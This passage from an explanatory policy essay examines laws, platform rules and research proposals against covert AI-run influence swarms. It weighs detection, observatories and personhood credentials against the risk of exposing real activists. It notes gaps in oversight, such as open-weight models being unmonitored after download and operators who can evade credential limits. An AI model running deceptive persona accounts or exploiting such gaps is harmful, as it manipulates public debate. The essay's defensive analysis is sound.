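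The Justice Department said that the FSB's use of American domains violated the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many US sanctions, and that paying for them violated money-laundering law. This argument had little to do with deception. The department used the same two laws later in 2024 to seize domains from the Doppelganger campaign, according to another of its announcements. An American political group could have run the same software without breaking the sanctions law, and the Russians could have avoided this particular seizure by buying their domains elsewhere.

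Since then, the government has closed or cut several offices that tracked such campaigns. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and told prosecutors to limit criminal foreign-agent cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage. In April, the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

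Officials argued that this work had led to the censorship of Americans. That concern is reasonable when a government tells platforms which posts it dislikes, but tracing who bought a domain is a different activity. American agencies can still do some tracing, since they helped trace the Chinese and Iranian campaigns of 2026. But with fewer specialists, platforms and activists are likely to get fewer warnings.

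### Britain and China

Britain's National Security Act of 2023 created a crime of foreign interference, which can include misrepresenting one's identity or purpose on behalf of a foreign power to manipulate how people take part in politics. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The Online Safety Act also requires platforms to act against this crime. The offense would probably cover a foreign state running the clinic volunteer's account to influence a vote in Parliament, but a British campaign could run the same account without committing it.

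China has some of the strictest labeling rules. Since September 2025, AI services have had to add visible labels to much of what they generate and hidden labels to the file data. Platforms have to check for the hidden labels and flag suspected AI content, and users have to declare AI content they post. Platforms must also verify users' real identities, even if users' public profiles show a pseudonym.

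These rules would make the volunteer harder to run inside China, but they also let the authorities identify real activists. Supporters of #MeToo in China used the words for "rice bunny," which sound like "me too," to avoid censorship. In 2024 a court sentenced Huang Xueqin, a journalist who had helped start the movement there, to five years in prison for inciting subversion. The rules also haven't prevented operators in China from running unlabeled accounts abroad.

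### Platform terms and model policies

Platforms and AI companies can ban conduct the law allows, and they don't have to identify the operator first. X forbids fake identities meant to deceive. Under its developer rules, automated accounts that use its official interface must identify themselves and whoever is responsible for them. Meta forbids coordinated inauthentic behavior and expects people on Facebook to use their everyday name. The name rule makes the volunteer easier to remove, but it also puts real activists who hide their names at risk.

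| | Relevant rule | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | No deceptive identities or networks of fake accounts | Logins, devices and behavior | Remove the accounts |
| Developer of a model on its own servers, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | No covert influence operations | Prompts and payments | Ban the customer |
| Meta, for its open-weight Llama models | No presenting output as human-written | Almost nothing after the download | Sue, if it can find the operator |
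| DeepSeek, for its open-weight R1 model | No limits on use in the license | Almost nothing after the download | Almost nothing |

Llama's license forbids what the clinic volunteer does, but Meta is unlikely to find out. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. The fake accounts don't need an especially powerful model. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which small open-weight models on ordinary hardware reduced the time and cost of writing short political posts for different personas.

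European law leaves this gap open. According to the European Commission, Article 50 applies to complete open-source systems but not to a model released as a component. Whoever turns the model into a social media agent generally becomes the provider and has to add the disclosure, but a person who wants the agent to pass as human has a strong reason to ignore that duty.

### Proposals that ask little of real activists

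In their paper on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues propose several further safeguards to make attacks more expensive and more likely to be discovered. They don't expect any of these safeguards to stop every swarm.

One proposed safeguard is to cut the revenue from fake engagement. Platforms would refuse to pay for content that swarms had spread, ignore fake likes when ranking posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. This would hurt the companies that sell fake followers and covert campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms would do it voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue.

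A state that wants to divide a movement doesn't need to make money from it, so lost revenue wouldn't deter it, though it would have fewer contractors to hire. A poorly designed version could also hurt activists. Suppose an activist's post has 100 genuine likes and an opponent buys it 900 fake ones. If the platform punishes posts with many fake likes, the opponent can cheaply silence the activist. Platforms should therefore discount fake engagement without penalizing the account that receives it, so that the post keeps the ranking it deserves.

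Schroeder and colleagues suggest an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, nonprofits and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence, study data in protected systems and publish verified incident reports. National regulators could then decide on penalties. Such a network could have compared X's data-center accounts with OpenAI's, or checked the rumor about Yandex before people began treating it as fact.

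The network would need data from platforms and protection from politicians, and it might get neither. The Stanford Internet Observatory did similar work until 2024, when the university wound it down after lawsuits and congressional investigations. Spreading the work across countries would make it harder for one government to stop, but it would also create more places from which someone could leak or demand data about activists. The network should therefore collect as little about individuals as possible. With that limit, it is one of the better proposals, because a mistaken report can be corrected before anyone loses an account.

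**Persuasion tests before release.** Before releasing a new model, AI companies would measure how much it changes people's opinions. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI already covers part of this, since signatories assess their most capable models for risks that include harmful manipulation. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the main risks in its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and left it to its usage rules and investigations.

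A passing score on a persuasion test would be hard to set, because users can make a model more persuasive after its release, and testing single conversations reveals little about a crowd of fake accounts. A more useful test would check whether a model refuses to run fifty fake activist accounts, and whether it still refuses after fine-tuning. For open-weight models, this testing must happen before release, because the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies.

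### Proposals that could expose or silence them

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms constantly scan for unusual coordination, with public audits by outsiders to check how well the scans work. The scans would examine who is posting and whether accounts are independent, so nobody would have to decide which opinions are true. Platforms would also tell the public promptly when they flag an account and provide a way to correct mistakes.

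Detectors could wrongly flag many real accounts, like the 1,980 in the earlier example of a day of action. If all of them appealed and each appeal took ten minutes, one reviewer would need about eight weeks to clear them, and the march would be long over. Audits can measure such errors, but an average error rate could hide a high rate for one movement in one week. Auditors should test detectors on past surges such as #MeToo and publish the results by community. Platforms should also warn an account's owner privately before publishing a flag, because calling an activist a "suspected bot" is damaging.

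Schroeder and colleagues suggest removing noncompliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets. They recognize that governments could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms. Removal from app stores is a concern because in 2019, after criticism from Chinese state media, Apple removed an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police. Fining platforms after a public hearing would be slower but safer.

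**Warnings for users.** Optional "AI shields" would show readers how likely a post is to come from a swarm of AI-run accounts and let them hide such posts. The scoring could run on the reader's own device to protect privacy. A wrong score would do less harm than a wrong suspension, because the post would be hidden only from readers who chose to hide such posts.

Schroeder and colleagues point out that swarms could submit false reports against their opponents. Warnings may also make unmarked posts look more trustworthy. Gordon Pennycook, who co-wrote the paper, reported this effect for news headlines in 2020. A shield could reduce both problems by showing evidence instead of a verdict. Readers can assess a notice such as "This account is three days old and has posted the same link as 40 others" themselves, but with a score of 83% they mostly have to trust the software.

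Schroeder and colleagues propose using openly labeled AI agents to warn the affected community and post accurate information when defenses fail to stop manipulation. They call this perhaps the "most perilous" of their ideas, because a government could use it to drown out dissent. They would allow it only with independent oversight, public criteria and proof of manipulation.

Those conditions are hardest to meet where the danger is greatest. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues describe how Ethiopia's government already organizes online influence to support its narratives. Democracies have also misused such tools. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts in the Philippines to discredit a Chinese Covid vaccine. Labels would prevent that deception, but a labeled government agent could still flood a protest hashtag. A movement's members or independent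 fact-checkers would be better placed than a government to send the warnings, and a single correction pinned above a discussion would leave more room for people than many helpful bots would.

According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the American, Canadian and Dutch agencies advised platforms after the 2024 seizure to verify that real people run their accounts, much as banks verify their customers' identities. These checks would stop many fake accounts, but they would also give companies, and any government that can compel them to hand over data, a record of who wrote what.

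Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a more private method in *Personhood credentials* (2024):

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and has not already received a credential from it.
2. The person's phone stores the credential.
3. When the person opens an account, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.
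4. The website receives a code that is always the same for that person on that site, but different on every other site.

The website can then limit each person to, say, three accounts without learning anyone's name. The issuer can't see where people use their credentials. This wouldn't stop the clinic volunteer, because her operator could use a real credential and let the AI write. It would make a crowd of volunteers harder to create:

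credentials needed = accounts ÷ accounts allowed per person

A network of 1,000 accounts would need 334 credentials. If people rented theirs out for $20 each, the operator would pay $6,680. A state could easily afford that, but any of the 334 people it recruited might reveal the operation.

Many real people would have trouble getting a credential. The World Bank estimated in 2021 that about 850 million people had no official identification. A government could also refuse credentials to its critics, and the mathematics doesn't protect someone whose phone the police have seized. Allowing several kinds of issuer would help people whom one issuer turns away. But it would also weaken the system, because an operator could collect five credentials per person if five issuers each provided one.

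Schroeder and colleagues recognize most of these dangers and recommend letting verified people post anonymously. They also mention symbolic subscription fees. A fee of one dollar a month per account would cost someone running 1,000 accounts $12,000 a year, but paying by card would link a survivor's pseudonym to their legal name.

Making the credential optional doesn't fully solve the problem, because if a platform ranks verified accounts higher, few people will see posts from those without credentials. A movement could benefit from a more limited use. For example, a platform could report how many different credential holders had used the #MeToo hashtag, without changing how it ranks the posts. That number would leave out many real supporters, but an operator with a thousand accounts could no longer inflate it as easily.
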